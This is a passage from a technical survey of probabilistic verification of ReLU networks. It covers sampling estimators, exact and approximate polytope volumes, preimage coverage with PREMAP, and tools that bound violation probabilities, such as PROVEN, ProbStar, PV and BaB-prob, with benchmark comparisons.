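|---|---|---|---|---|
| PREMAP | 1,002 | 78.7% | 0% | 656 s |
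| ε-ProVe | 4,929 | 85.0% | 0.3% | 260 s |
| RF-ProVe | 136 | 90.1% | 0.3% | 66 s |

The fresh samples were essential. Without them, RF-ProVe returned 308 boxes, and 3.4% of the inputs in them were wrong.

The measured error is below the claimed 0.5% bound, but the proof does not establish that bound for the whole collection of boxes. RF-ProVe chooses its sample size as if it were testing only one box, which allows a 0.1% chance of error per box. A forest of 500 trees can propose 8,000 boxes, and if all of them fell just short of the required purity, about eight would pass. Overlap can also raise the error, because two boxes can share nearly all of their correct inputs but none of their wrong ones. Their union can then be almost 1% wrong even if each box is only 0.5% wrong.

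### Sampling without boxes for networks with memory

The newest method in this line of work does not use boxes. In *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Marzari and Marchesini (2026) study recurrent networks, which carry a hidden state from one step to the next as a memory of earlier inputs. Their tool, RNN-ProVe, fixes the current input and estimates the share of hidden states that lead to a bad action.

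Most hidden states can never occur, so the tool first trains a classifier to recognise the ones that can. It then draws random hidden states, keeps those the classifier accepts, and reports the share of these that lead to a bad action, with an error margin from Hoeffding's bound.

In the smallest test, an agent had to cross a 4×4 grid without hitting obstacles. RNN-ProVe drew a million hidden states, kept the 127,359 that its classifier accepted, and estimated a violation rate of 1.42% in 0.03 seconds. A baseline that used linear bounds and an exact list of the possible hidden states gave 1.44% in 223 seconds. Sampling without the classifier gave 23.87%, because most of the sampled states were impossible. On a 16×16 grid, the baseline did not finish within 45 minutes, while RNN-ProVe took 0.02 seconds.

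The error margin can be too small when the classifier makes mistakes. On the 16×16 grid, the classifier was wrong in 1.64% of its test cases, and Marzari and Marchesini add this figure to the margin, for a total of 2.61 percentage points. But the tool kept only 12.7% of the random states. If the classifier wrongly accepted 1.64% of all the states drawn, these would make up about 13% of the states kept, and the estimate of 0.79% could be off by far more than the stated margin.

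For very small problems or very rare violations, the samples needed could outnumber the possible hidden states. Marzari and Marchesini recommend checking every state in those cases.

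## Volumes of polytopes and of unions of linear regions

Boxes can only approximate the slanted edges of a violation set, but polytopes can match them, because the violating inputs with a given activation pattern are defined by a list of linear inequalities. The violation set is a union of such polytopes, one for each activation pattern with violating inputs.

### One polytope for each activation pattern

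The running example has four patterns, and a violation means y ≥ 1/2:

| First neuron | Second neuron | Output y | Violating inputs | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| active | inactive | x1 + x2 − 1 | triangle with corners (1/2, 1), (1, 1) and (3/4, 3/4) | 1/16 |
| active | active | 2·x2 − 1 | triangle with corners (3/4, 3/4), (1, 3/4) and (1, 1) | 1/32 |
| inactive | inactive | 0 | none | 0 |
| inactive | active | x2 − x1 | none | 0 |

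The areas add up to exactly 3/32, whereas the bounds from box splitting only approached this value.

The two triangles share the edge from (3/4, 3/4) to (1, 1), where the second neuron's sum is zero. The edge has no area, so including it in both triangles does not change the total. In general, two different patterns differ in at least one neuron, so their polytopes can meet only where that neuron's sum is zero. However, if a neuron's sum is zero throughout a region, which happens when its bias is zero and all its inputs are inactive, the inequalities for "active" and "inactive" both hold there, so the region appears twice. Treating a sum of zero as inactive removes the duplicate.

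Each polytope is defined by one inequality for each neuron, two for each input and a few for the property. For φ2 on an ACAS Xu network, that makes 300 + 10 + 4 = 314 inequalities in five dimensions, most of them redundant. If the property contains an "or", one pattern can produce several polytopes, which can overlap.

### Computing a volume exactly

A simplex is a polytope with d + 1 corners in d dimensions, such as a triangle or a tetrahedron. Its volume is 1/d! times the absolute value of the determinant of the matrix formed by the d edge vectors from one corner. The larger triangle has edge vectors (−1/4, 1/4) and (1/4, 1/4) from the corner (3/4, 3/4). Their determinant is −1/8, so the area is 1/16.

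For any other polytope, a program can find the corners, cut the polytope into simplices and add up their volumes, but there can be far more corners than inequalities. A cube in 20 dimensions has 40 inequalities and 1,048,576 corners, and cutting it into simplices always produces at least 33 billion pieces, because even the largest simplex that fits inside the cube is tiny. In five dimensions the amount of computation is modest, since a polytope with 314 inequalities has at most 96,410 corners. Qhull, a widely used program for such geometry, does not support medium-sized inputs in nine or more dimensions, according to its documentation.

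Jim Lawrence published a formula in 1991 that doesn't require cutting the polytope into pieces. It uses a linear function that changes along every edge, and it assigns each corner a simplex with a plus or minus sign. For the larger triangle, x1 works as the function. The simplex at each corner is the triangle enclosed by the line x1 = 0 and the corner's two edges, extended until they reach that line. An edge that points to the right from the corner is extended backwards. The sign is minus if exactly one of the two edges is extended backwards, and plus otherwise.

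| Corner | Edges extended backwards | Signed area |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0 | +1/2 |
| (1/2, 1) | 2 | +1/8 |
| (3/4, 3/4) | 1 | −9/16 |
| Total | | 1/16 |

The formula requires exactly d edges at each corner, which a tiny shift of the inequalities can ensure. Evaluating it still requires visiting every corner. It is also sensitive to rounding, because large terms of opposite sign cancel. Here the terms are up to nine times as large as the answer, and in high dimensions the ratio can be so large that ordinary computer arithmetic leaves no correct digits.

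### Why exact volume is hard

Martin Dyer and Alan Frieze proved in 1988 that computing the exact volume of a polytope is #P-hard. *Deterministic Volume Estimation of Truncated Hypercubes* notes that this is true even for a unit cube cut by a single inequality a·x ≤ b with whole-number weights. If a violation means y > 0, this set is the violation set of the one-neuron network y = ReLU(b − a·x), except for a boundary with no volume. Deciding whether this network has a violation is trivial, but computing the exact fraction of the cube's volume that violates the property is #P-hard.

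A short argument shows where the difficulty comes from. Let all the weights be positive, let V(b) be the volume, and for a set S of inputs let a(S) be the sum of their weights. Then

d! · a₁ · … · a_d · V(b) = Σ_S (−1)^|S| · max(0, b − a(S))^d

where the sum runs over all 2^d sets of inputs. For two inputs with weight 1 and b = 3/2, the right-hand side is 9/4 − 1/4 − 1/4 = 7/4, so V = 7/8, which is the area of the unit square below the line x1 + x2 = 3/2.

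As b moves between neighbouring whole numbers k and k + 1, the same sets contribute, so the right-hand side is a polynomial in b. Its leading coefficient is the number of even-sized sets with a(S) ≤ k minus the number of odd-sized ones. We can recover this coefficient from V at d + 1 values of b in this range. To remove the signs, we add a number M larger than the sum of all weights to each weight, and let b lie between jM + k and jM + k + 1. Every set with fewer than j inputs now contributes, and a set with exactly j inputs contributes only if its original weight is at most k. From the coefficient we can therefore compute how many sets of size j have weight at most k. Summing over j gives the total number of sets with weight at most k, and computing this total is a well-known #P-complete problem.

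Approximating the volume of a cube cut by one inequality is much easier. *Deterministic Volume Estimation of Truncated Hypercubes* gives a polynomial-time method without randomness. The method requires nonnegative weights, but any single inequality can be rewritten to meet this requirement, since replacing an input x by 1 − x flips the sign of its weight. With several inequalities, an input can have a positive weight in one and a negative weight in another, so the replacement still leaves a negative weight.

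Deterministic approximation fails badly for general convex bodies if the algorithm can only test whether a given point lies in the body. György Elekes showed this with a simple argument in 1986, and Imre Bárány and Zoltán Füredi strengthened the result a year later. Suppose the algorithm tests m points in a ball of radius 1 and all of them lie in the body. The body could be the whole ball or only the smallest convex set that contains the m points. In the second case, m small balls cover the body, each with the segment from the large ball's centre to one of the points as its diameter. Each small ball has at most 2^(−d) of the large ball's volume, so the smaller set has at most m/2^d of it. With a million tests in 100 dimensions, the two possible volumes differ by a factor of more than 10²⁴, and a deterministic algorithm must give the same estimate for both.

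This argument does not apply to a polytope in a linear region, because its inequalities are known. Even so, *Deterministically approximating the volume of a Kostka polytope* (2025) reports that the best known deterministic polynomial-time algorithm for general polytopes is only guaranteed to approximate the volume within a factor of exp(O(d log d)), which is worse than exponential in the dimension d.

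### Random walks in a convex body

Dyer, Frieze and Ravi Kannan showed in 1991 that a randomized algorithm can approximate the volume of any convex body within a factor of 1 + ε in polynomial time, using only a test of whether a given point lies in the body.

Plain sampling from a simple shape around or inside the body does not work. The ball that just fits inside a unit cube in 100 dimensions has about 2 × 10⁻⁷⁰ of the cube's volume, so random points in the cube would never hit it. The algorithm instead compares the body K with a sequence of slightly smaller bodies:

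1. Start with a ball of radius r inside K, whose volume is known.
2. Let K_i be the part of K within distance r·2^(i/d) of the ball's centre, and increase i until K_i is all of K.
3. Estimate each ratio vol(K_(i−1))/vol(K_i) as the share of random points in K_i that also lie in K_(i−1).
4. Divide the volume of the starting ball by the product of the ratios.

Enlarging K_(i−1) by the factor 2^(1/d) doubles its volume and produces a set that contains K_i, so every ratio is at least 1/2 and easy to estimate. The cube in 100 dimensions needs 333 ratios.

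Step 3 uses a random walk to sample points from a convex body. From its current position, the walk picks a random nearby point and moves there if the point lies in the body. After enough steps, its position is nearly uniformly distributed over the body.

The original algorithm took a number of steps proportional to d²³, ignoring logarithmic factors. Researchers have since improved the walks, the sequence of intermediate shapes, and rounding, a preliminary change of coordinates that makes the body about equally wide in every direction. *Near-Optimal Oracle Bounds for Isotropic Rounding* (Liu, Stepin and colleagues, 2026) reduced the number of questions needed for rounding to about d³. Combined with an earlier algorithm for well-rounded bodies, this approximates the volume of any convex body with about d³/ε² questions. For d = 100 and a fixed ε, the count falls from 10⁴⁶ to 10⁶, ignoring constants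 and logarithms. The best known lower bound is about d². According to *Improved Upper and Lower Bounds for Quantum Convex-Body Volume Estimation* (Zhang, 2026), a quantum computer could use fewer questions, about d^(5/2) + d^(3/2)/ε.

The walk is fast because a convex body has no bottlenecks. The Kannan–Lovász–Simonovits conjecture of 1995 makes this precise. After rounding, any surface that cuts the body in two has an area of at least a constant times the volume of the smaller part, and the constant does not depend on the dimension. Bizeul, Klartag and Lehec (2026) proved the conjecture in *Presenting a proof of the Kannan-Lovász-Simonovits conjecture*, and they credit ChatGPT with most of the proofs and ideas. Earlier bounds depended on the dimension only through logarithms, so the proof improves the counts above by at most logarithmic factors.

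In practice, software takes fewer steps than the theorems require and uses heuristics to decide when to stop, so its error estimates are not guarantees. Augustin Chevallier, Frédéric Cazals and Paul Fearnhead reported in 2022 that their program needed a few minutes on one processor core for polytopes with up to 500 dimensions. Exact methods cannot handle nearly that many dimensions, but an MNIST classifier has even more, with 784 inputs.

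### Many pieces, no longer convex

None of this makes the violation volume of a network easy to approximate, because the violation set need not be convex. The quadrilateral in the running example is convex, but a network that computes |x − 1/2| from one input and violates its property when the output is at least 0.4 fails on two separate intervals, from 0 to 0.1 and from 0.9 to 1. A walk with small steps that starts in one interval never reaches the other. *Volume of quasi-homogeneous sublevel sets* (2026) notes that random walks may need exponentially many steps on non-convex sets.

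A better walk cannot solve this in general. The one-hidden-layer network for the formula (x1 or x2) and (not x1 or x3) reaches its maximum output of 3/2 only at the four corners of the cube that satisfy the formula. If the threshold for a violation is lowered from 3/2 to 5/4, the inputs near each of these corners also become violations while the rest of the cube stays safe, so the violation set has a positive volume. The same construction gives a volume of zero for an unsatisfiable formula, so an algorithm that approximated the violation volume within any fixed factor would decide satisfiability.

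A tool can instead estimate the volume of the polytope in each linear region separately. The polytopes overlap only on their faces, so if each estimate is within 10% of the true volume, their sum is within 10% of the total. However, the number of polytopes can be exponential in the number of neurons, and Stargalla and colleagues proved that this number is itself hard to compute.

The polytopes of bad inputs can overlap within a linear region. For example, a digit classifier makes a mistake if any of the nine wrong digits scores higher than the right one. Each wrong digit therefore has its own polytope of bad inputs in the region, and an input lies in two polytopes if two wrong digits score higher than the right one. Adding the volumes would count that input twice, and correcting for every overlap could require computing 2⁹ − 1 volumes.

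Richard Karp and Michael Luby devised a way round this, originally to count the models of formulas that join "and" groups with "or". Given k pieces with known volumes that add up to W, their method works as follows:

1. Choose a piece with probability proportional to its volume, and draw a random point in it.
2. Count how many pieces contain the point, and record 1 divided by that number.
3. Repeat, average the recorded values, and multiply by W.

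A point that lies in three pieces is three times as likely to be drawn as a point that lies in one, and the weight of 1/3 exactly cancels this. For example, suppose one wrong class wins on the box with x1 ≥ 1/2 and x2 ≥ 3/4, and another on the box with x1 ≥ 3/4 and x2 ≥ 1/2. Each box has area 1/8, so W = 1/4. Half of each box lies in the other, so half of the recorded values are 1 and half are 1/2. Their average is 3/4, so the union has area 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16.

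No point lies in more than k pieces, so the average is at least 1/k, however small the pieces are. By Chebyshev's inequality, 80,000 points are enough to estimate the volume of a union of nine pieces to within 10% with 99% confidence. Plain sampling needs more points as violations become rarer, but the Karp–Luby method does not. It does need a list of the pieces, their volumes and a way to draw points from each, so it accounts for overlaps but does not reduce the number of linear regions that must be listed.

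### Covering the set with fewer polytopes

The preimage of a set of outputs is the set of inputs that the network maps into it. The violation set is the preimage of the bad outputs, and the safe set is the preimage of the good ones. Exact computation takes one polytope per linear region. Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska (2023), in *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks*, instead use linear bound propagation to find polytopes that lie entirely inside the preimage but can each span many linear regions. (This is a different team from the one behind BNNQuanalyst.)

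Suppose ℓ(x) is a linear function that never exceeds the network's output y. Wherever ℓ(x) ≥ 1/2, y is also at least 1/2, so the inputs in the region that satisfy ℓ(x) ≥ 1/2 form a polytope containing only violations. Similarly, a linear upper bound on y gives an outer polytope that contains every violation.

In the running example, the first neuron's output is at least x1 + x2 − 1, and on the unit square the second neuron's output is at most (x1 − x2 + 1)/2. Subtracting gives

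y ≥ (x1 + 3·x2 − 3)/2

and the right-hand side reaches 1/2 only at the corner (1, 1). The polytope is a single point, so the region needs splitting.

| Split | Polytopes with positive area | Area | Share of the violation set |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 0 | 0% |
| At x2 = 1/2 | 1 | 1/64 | 16.7% |
| At x2 = 1/2, then at x1 = 1/2 | 1 | 1/24 | 44.4% |
| On the second neuron's state | 2 | 3/32 | 100% |

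Splitting on the second neuron alone gives the exact answer. The first neuron needs no split because its lower bound, x1 + x2 − 1, is exact wherever the neuron is active, and all violations lie in that region.

The algorithm of Zhang and colleagues repeats four steps. It first picks the part of the region where it estimates from random samples that the gap between the preimage and the polytopes found so far is largest. It then splits that part, either by halving it along one input or by dividing it according to the state of one neuron. Next, it computes new linear bounds for both parts, and finally it adjusts the slopes of those bounds to make the polytopes larger. The last step requires knowing how the volume responds to small changes in the slopes. A yes-or-no test of whether each sampled point is inside a polytope doesn't provide this, so the algorithm replaces the test with a smooth function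 of how far the point is from satisfying the inequalities. The sampling only guides the search, so each polytope lies inside the preimage regardless of the samples, apart from rounding errors.

### How many polytopes it takes

In *PREMAP*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) extended the method with outer polytopes, better rules for choosing splits, and a way to use each neuron split's condition to tighten the bounds throughout the network. They compared it with an exact method on small networks with one hidden layer. The figures are averages over four outputs of a network that assigns cars to parking lots and over nine networks for vertical collision avoidance between aircraft. PREMAP's target was to cover 90% of each preimage.

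| Task | Hidden neurons | Exact polytopes | Exact time | PREMAP polytopes | PREMAP time | Share covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle parking | 20 | 13 | 53 minutes | 4 | 1.1 s | 94.5% |
| Aircraft (VCAS) | 21 | 131 | 106 minutes | 15 | 10.8 s | 90.8% |

The speed-up reflects the slowness of the exact method as much as the speed of PREMAP. The exact method's time doubles with one extra neuron, and both times are consistent with checking all 2²⁰ or 2²¹ combinations of neuron states at 3 milliseconds each. Few of these combinations can occur, since twenty lines cut a plane into at most 211 pieces, and 21 planes cut the three-dimensional space of inputs that vary in the aircraft task into at most 1,562. An exact method that moved from each region to its neighbours would probably finish in seconds or minutes.

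Larger networks are a better test because the exact method cannot handle them. In these experiments the target was 75% of the inputs that lead to the desired output. The first three tasks use controllers trained by reinforcement learning, and the last three use one MNIST classifier with 600 hidden neurons.

| Task | Inputs that vary | Polytopes | Share covered | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole (balancing a pole) | 4 | 66 | 75.5% | 31 s |
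| Lunarlander | 8 | 97 | 75.1% | 76 s |
| Dubinsrejoin (formation flight) | 8 | 677 | 75.0% | 590 s |
| MNIST, every pixel changes by up to 0.07 | 784 | 40 | 75.6% | 29 s |
| MNIST, every pixel changes by up to 0.09 | 784 | 563 | 75.1% | 366 s |
| MNIST, any change to a central 4×4 patch | 16 | 678 | 42.7% | 514 s |

The number of input variables does not determine the difficulty. The patch varies only 16 pixels, but it was harder than small changes to all 784, probably because extreme pixel values leave more neurons that could be either active or inactive.

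Whether it is better to split on inputs or on neurons depends on the task. On smaller regions of the three control tasks, splitting on inputs needed 3, 36 and 2 polytopes, while splitting on neurons needed 106, 134 and 226, because one cut through a low-dimensional region can fix whether many neurons are active or inactive. With 784 inputs, testing each one as a possible cut can exhaust a GPU's memory, so PREMAP splits on neurons instead.

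Even if every input in the region is safe, polytopes that cover 75% of it prove only that the violation rate is at most 25%. Proving a rate below 1% requires polytopes that cover more than 99% of the region, and for Dubinsrejoin the number of polytopes rises steeply as the target coverage approaches 100%. The covered share is also an estimate, because the exact volume of the preimage is unknown. Marzari and colleagues object that methods of this kind have no theoretical bound on how much they cover and must check it by sampling as they run.

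For an MNIST image whose pixels may change by up to 0.04, the complete verifier α,β-CROWN returned "unknown" after 267 seconds, while PREMAP took 3 seconds to find two polytopes that together contained every sampled image. This shows that misclassified images are rare in the region, but samples cannot rule out a small gap between the polytopes, so whether the region contains any misclassified image remains open.

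### Proving that a proportion is at least p

Inner polytopes can prove statements such as "at least 90% of inputs in this region lead to the right output". If polytopes inside the safe set take up 90% of the region's volume, the statement is true. To keep exact volume computations to a minimum, the 2023 algorithm works in two stages:

1. After each refinement, estimate the total volume of the polytopes by sampling.
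2. If the estimate reaches p, compute the exact volume with Qhull, and return "true" only if that also reaches p. Otherwise continue refining.

The polytopes do not overlap, so their exact total volume is the sum of their individual volumes. For the parking network with p = 95%, two polytopes covered exactly 95.2% of the region after about a second. For an aircraft network with p = 90%, six polytopes covered 90.8% after 5.6 seconds. The violation rates in these regions are therefore at most 4.8% and 9.2%, with certainty rather than at a confidence level.

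Zhang and colleagues also prove that the algorithm is complete if it splits on neurons and has no time limit. Once it has split on every undecided neuron, the polytopes equal the safe set, so a volume below p disproves the statement. The printed algorithm is not quite complete, because if the sampled estimate is too low at that point, it returns "false" without computing the exact volume, even if the true volume is above p. Computing the exact volume before returning "false" would fix this.

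The later PREMAP paper states that outer polytopes cannot support this kind of verification. They cannot prove that the safe share is at least p, but they can disprove it. If polytopes that contain the whole safe set take up less than p of the region, the safe share is below p, and the tool can stop long before it has split on every neuron.

A more serious change in the PREMAP version is that its printed algorithm no longer computes exact volumes and returns "true" as soon as the sampled estimate reaches p, although the soundness proof still assumes exact volumes. The change may reflect the larger tasks, since Lunarlander has eight inputs. For p = 90%, the reported share is 90.0% for both Cartpole (after 12 seconds) and Lunarlander (after 429 seconds). An algorithm that stops at the first estimate to reach the threshold is likely to stop on one that is slightly too high, so the polytopes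 may cover a little less than 90%. The statements being checked are probably still true, because the polytopes leave out part of the safe set, but the printed algorithm does not prove them.

If a sampled volume is acceptable, the polytopes are not needed to estimate the share of inputs that are safe. Running the network on random inputs estimates that share directly, including the part of the safe set that the polytopes miss. Computing the polytopes' volumes exactly gives a proof instead of an estimate. Even without exact volumes, the polytopes are useful to an engineer who wants to know where the safe inputs lie.

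## Guaranteed lower and upper bounds on the probability of a violation

Computing exact volumes requires visiting every polytope, which is feasible only for small networks. Uniform inputs are also a poor model of many real systems. Engineers usually model sensor noise, for example, with a normal (Gaussian) distribution. Several tools therefore weight the inputs by a distribution and compute an interval that contains the probability of a violation.

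### Safe, violating and undecided parts

These tools all divide the inputs into parts that do not overlap, then use linear bounds to try to prove that a part is entirely safe or entirely violating. Each safe part raises the lower bound L on the safe probability, and each violating part lowers the upper bound U:

L = Σ P(safe parts)

U = 1 − Σ P(violating parts)

The true safe probability lies between L and U, so the violation probability lies between 1 − U and 1 − L. The gap U − L is the total probability of the undecided parts.

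Suppose the two inputs of the running example are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 1/2 and standard deviation 1/6. The unit square then extends three standard deviations from the mean in each direction and contains 99.46% of the probability. For this simple network, the exact violation probability over the whole plane is 1.07%.

Cutting the square into boxes with sides of 1/4, as before, leaves one violating box and one undecided box. Under this distribution, the violating box has probability 0.43% and the undecided one 2.84%. The 0.54% of inputs outside the square are also undecided, because the linear bounds do not cover them. The safe probability therefore lies between 96.2% and 99.6%.

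The tools differ mainly in the shape of the parts, which determines how hard it is to compute a part's probability. For a box and independent inputs, the probability is a product with one factor per input. If the inputs are also normal, a single linear inequality is just as easy, because a weighted sum of independent normal variables is also normal. The probability that several inequalities hold at once generally has no closed formula, so a program has to integrate numerically or sample.

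### One pass without splitting

Weng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *PROVEN*, use a single linear inequality and never split. Suppose a linear function a·x + b never exceeds the network's safety margin, which is positive when the input is safe. Every input with a·x + b > 0 is then safe. If the inputs are normal with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, this gives

P(safe) ≥ Φ( (a·μ + b) / √(aᵀΣa) )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most z. Decision verifiers already compute a and b, so the extra calculation takes almost no time.

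In the running example, the output on the unit square is at most (x1 + x2)/2, so every input with x1 + x2 < 1 is safe. These inputs have probability 50%, which is a correct lower bound on the probability of safety but far below the true value of 98.93%.

Weng and colleagues also derive a version for independent, bounded noise from Hoeffding's inequality. They use it to find the largest noise level at which at least 99.99% of noisy images keep their class, and compare this with the largest level at which linear bounds prove that every noisy image keeps its class.

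| Network | Noise level proved for all images | Noise level proved for 99.99% | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers of 20 neurons | 0.0275 | 0.0491 | 79% |
| MNIST, 4 layers of 1,024 neurons | 0.0096 | 0.0129 | 34% |
| CIFAR-10 (colour photographs), 7 layers of 1,024 neurons | 0.0019 | 0.0021 | 11% |

The increase is smaller for the larger networks because their linear bounds are looser. Accepting a much lower probability hardly raises the noise level. For the smallest network, requiring only 5% of noisy images to keep their class raises it from 0.0491 to 0.0531. Beyond this level, the linear bounds loosen so quickly that they soon prove almost nothing.

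The formula for normal noise is flawed because it counts many images for which the linear bounds may be wrong. The bounds hold only on a bounded region, and Weng and colleagues limit the noise so that each pixel stays in that region with probability 99.7%. But if the noise on an MNIST image's 784 pixels is independent, all of them stay in the region with probability 0.9973^784, or about 12%. For 99.7% of whole images to stay inside, the region would have to extend about 4.6 standard deviations instead of three.

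### Carrying the distribution through the network

ProbStar follows each activation pattern separately. *ProbStar Temporal Logic for Verifying Temporal Properties of Learning-enabled Systems* (Tran, 2025) defines a ProbStar as a set of points c + Vα, where c is a centre, V is a matrix and α is a vector of normal variables that must satisfy linear inequalities Cα ≤ d. The probability of a ProbStar is the probability that α satisfies these inequalities.

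This form makes each layer easy to process. A linear layer changes c and V but not the inequalities. At a ReLU neuron that could be active or inactive, the tool splits the set in two, adds one inequality to each half, and sets the neuron's output to zero in the inactive half. *NNV* (2020), which describes an earlier tool, explains that both operations are easier on sets of this form than on ordinary polytopes.

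In the running example, x1 = 1/2 + α1/6 and x2 = 1/2 + α2/6. When the first neuron is active and the second inactive, the output is (α1 + α2)/6, so a violation requires α1 < α2 and α1 + α2 ≥ 3. This has probability 0.85%. The pattern with both neurons active adds 0.22%, for an exact total of 1.07%.

A larger network has too many patterns to follow, so the tool can drop sets whose probability is below a cutoff. The total probability of the dropped sets is the gap between the lower and upper bounds. *StarV*, a tool by Tran, Choi and colleagues, combines this kind of analysis with yes-or-no verification.

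### Splitting the inputs

Boetius and colleagues split the input region into boxes. Their algorithm, PV, repeats these steps:

1. Choose a batch of undecided boxes with the highest probability.
2. Compute linear bounds on the network's output over each box.
3. Add the probability of each box proved safe or violating to the matching total.
4. Halve the remaining boxes along the input that a quick estimate suggests will tighten the bounds most.

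The probability of a box is easy to compute only if the inputs are independent. For correlated normal inputs, PV writes the input as x = Aw + μ with independent variables w, adds this linear step to the front of the network, and splits the space of w into boxes instead.

L and U are valid after every step, so the user can stop at any time. The table shows the intervals PV computed for the violation rate of φ2 on three ACAS Xu networks, assuming uniform inputs. PV ran on an old desktop computer without a graphics processor. The last column comes from an exact counter that took between 4.5 and 12.5 hours per network.

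| Network | After 10 seconds | After 1 minute | After 1 hour | Exact rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 0.17% to 2.92% | 0.61% to 2.26% | 1.12% to 1.75% | 1.43% |
| 4.9 | 0.00% to 3.31% | 0.00% to 1.55% | 0.08% to 0.29% | 0.15% |
| 5.8 | 0.90% to 4.13% | 1.55% to 3.10% | 1.97% to 2.57% | 2.20% |

CountingProVe needed hours to return intervals about 3 percentage points wide, and these had a small probability of being wrong. PV's intervals are certain to be correct, apart from rounding errors.

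The last part of the gap is by far the slowest to close. With five inputs, halving the gap takes about 2⁴ = 16 times as many boxes along the boundary. Sixty times the computation should therefore narrow the gap by a factor of about 60^(1/4), or 2.8. For networks 4.3 and 5.8, it narrowed by a factor of 2.6 between one minute and one hour. At the predicted rate, a gap ten times narrower would take about 10,000 times as long.

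Li and colleagues try to use fewer boxes by choosing better cuts. They sample inputs from the undecided box with the highest probability and keep mostly those whose output is close to the safety threshold. They then fit a regression tree, a model that predicts the output by repeatedly cutting the box along one input at a time. The cuts tend to follow the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs, so large boxes can cover the areas away from it. Linear bounds then check each new box, which they call a probabilistic hull. The samples affect only where the cuts fall, so a poor sample can widen the interval but not make it wrong.

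They compared the method with ProbStar on nine ACAS Xu networks with normally distributed inputs. The gap between its lower and upper bounds ranged from 0.015 to 0.076, compared with 0.046 to 0.120 for ProbStar. The method was also faster than ProbStar on every network, taking between 47 and 386 seconds.

However, a narrower gap is not better for every purpose. On eight of the nine networks, ProbStar had the lower U, which means it found more violations. For network 1.6, ProbStar's lower bound on the violation probability was 0.28%, whereas the regression-tree interval starts at zero. If both intervals are valid, so is their overlap, which is narrower than either interval on these eight networks.

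The second test used rocket-landing controllers with nine inputs and 100 hidden neurons. The properties require the controller to correct a tilt to the right or left.

| Network and property | Gap with ProbStar | Gap with regression trees |
|---|---|---|
| Network 0, right tilt | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Network 0, left tilt | 0.83 | 0.27 |
| Network 1, right tilt | 0.55 | 0.23 |
| Network 1, left tilt | 0.36 | 0.08 |

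Bounds 0.65 apart leave the probability of a violation largely unknown. The regression-tree runs took only 13 to 34 seconds because they ignored boxes with a probability below one in a thousand, so longer runs would narrow the gaps. But by the same reasoning as before, halving the gap with nine inputs takes about 2⁸ = 256 times as many boxes.

### Splitting on neurons

The fastest decision verifiers for large networks split on neurons instead of inputs. *BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) uses the same kind of splitting to bound probabilities. Each branch fixes the states of some neurons. Linear bounds on those neurons' sums and on the safety margin then give two polytopes for the branch.

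The inner polytope contains only safe inputs in the branch. In it, the lower bound on the safety margin is positive, the lower bound on each active neuron's sum is at least 0, and the upper bound on each inactive neuron's sum is below 0. The outer polytope swaps the lower and upper bounds in these conditions, so it contains every safe input in the branch. The probabilities of the two polytopes are therefore lower and upper bounds on the probability that an input is in the branch and safe, and adding these bounds over all branches gives L and U.

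A branch with t fixed neurons has t + 1 inequalities. If the inputs are normally distributed, the t + 1 weighted sums in those inequalities are jointly normal, so the integral has t + 1 dimensions even if the network has thousands of inputs. With t = 0, this is the formula of Weng and colleagues.

In the running example, the choice of neuron makes a large difference:

| Neurons split | Safe probability at least | Violation probability at least | Gap |
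|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| First only | 98.3% | 0% | 1.7% |
| Second only | 67.6% | 1.07% | 31.3% |
| Both | 98.93% | 1.07% | 0 |

If the question is whether the safe probability is at least 95%, splitting on the first neuron is enough to answer it.

In deeper networks, splitting on a neuron can leave some inputs unassigned. A second-layer neuron's sum is a linear function of the inputs only where the states of the first-layer neurons that feed it are known. Until those states are known, the tool has only linear lower and upper bounds on the sum. An input is in neither branch's inner polytope if the lower bound is negative at that input and the upper bound is not. Wang and Tsiotras call the probability of such inputs the neuron's uncertainty level.

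One version of BaB-prob splits neurons layer by layer, so the uncertainty level is always zero. The other ranks neurons by how much a split should improve the output bound and skips those with a high uncertainty level. The layer-by-layer version did better on fully connected networks, but the ranked version did better on convolutional networks, where it needed up to a hundred times fewer splits. Convolutional networks process images with small repeated filters and can have tens of thousands of neurons in a layer.

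### Why the number of inputs matters

Wang and Tsiotras compared the tools on benchmarks from the 2025 verification competition. They replaced each input region with normally distributed noise of a similar size and asked whether the safe probability was at least 95%. Each tool had 120 seconds per question. The table shows the share of questions each tool answered, using the better of the two versions of BaB-prob.

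| Benchmark | Inputs | PROVEN | PV | BaB-prob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| linearizenn | 4 | 20% | 100% | 95% |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 10% | 92% | 48% |
| cersyve (control tasks) | 2 to 5 | 0% | 92% | 100% |
| safenlp (text classification) | 30 | 35% | 41.5% | 99.8% |
| relusplitter, MNIST | 784 | 19% | 19% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs, 100 classes) | 3,072 | 49% | 7% | 57% |

PV, which splits on inputs, did best on two of the three benchmarks with at most five inputs, and BaB-prob, which splits on neurons, did best on all the other benchmarks. The difference comes from how much each split tightens the bounds. Suppose a neuron gives all its inputs weights of equal size. With five inputs, halving the range of one input narrows the range of the neuron's sum by 10%, and it does so for every neuron in the first layer. With 784 inputs, it narrows the range by only 0.06%, so a box needs hundreds of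 cuts before the bounds improve noticeably. Splitting on a neuron removes the error from that neuron's linear bounds regardless of the number of inputs. But each split fixes the state of only one neuron, which is slow when a region is so large that many of an ACAS Xu network's 300 neurons can change state.

PV is also at a disadvantage before it makes any split, because it counts a box only if the whole box is safe, whereas PROVEN counts every input on the safe side of a linear inequality. On CIFAR-100, PROVEN therefore answered seven times as many questions as PV without splitting.

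PV's running time depends less on the size of the network than on the number of inputs. Boetius and colleagues tested PV on a fairness property of networks that predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. With four inputs, the running time hardly changed between 10 and 10,000 neurons. With a single layer of ten neurons, PV finished within 30 minutes for up to seven inputs but reached the one-hour time limit with eight.

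The comparison probably understates what PV can do. PV gains speed by bounding many boxes at once, but Wang and Tsiotras ran it with batches of only four or eight boxes in these tests. Larger batches might help with 30 inputs but are unlikely to help with 3,072, since halving the range of every input once would produce 2³⁰⁷² boxes.

### Deciding a threshold or closing the gap

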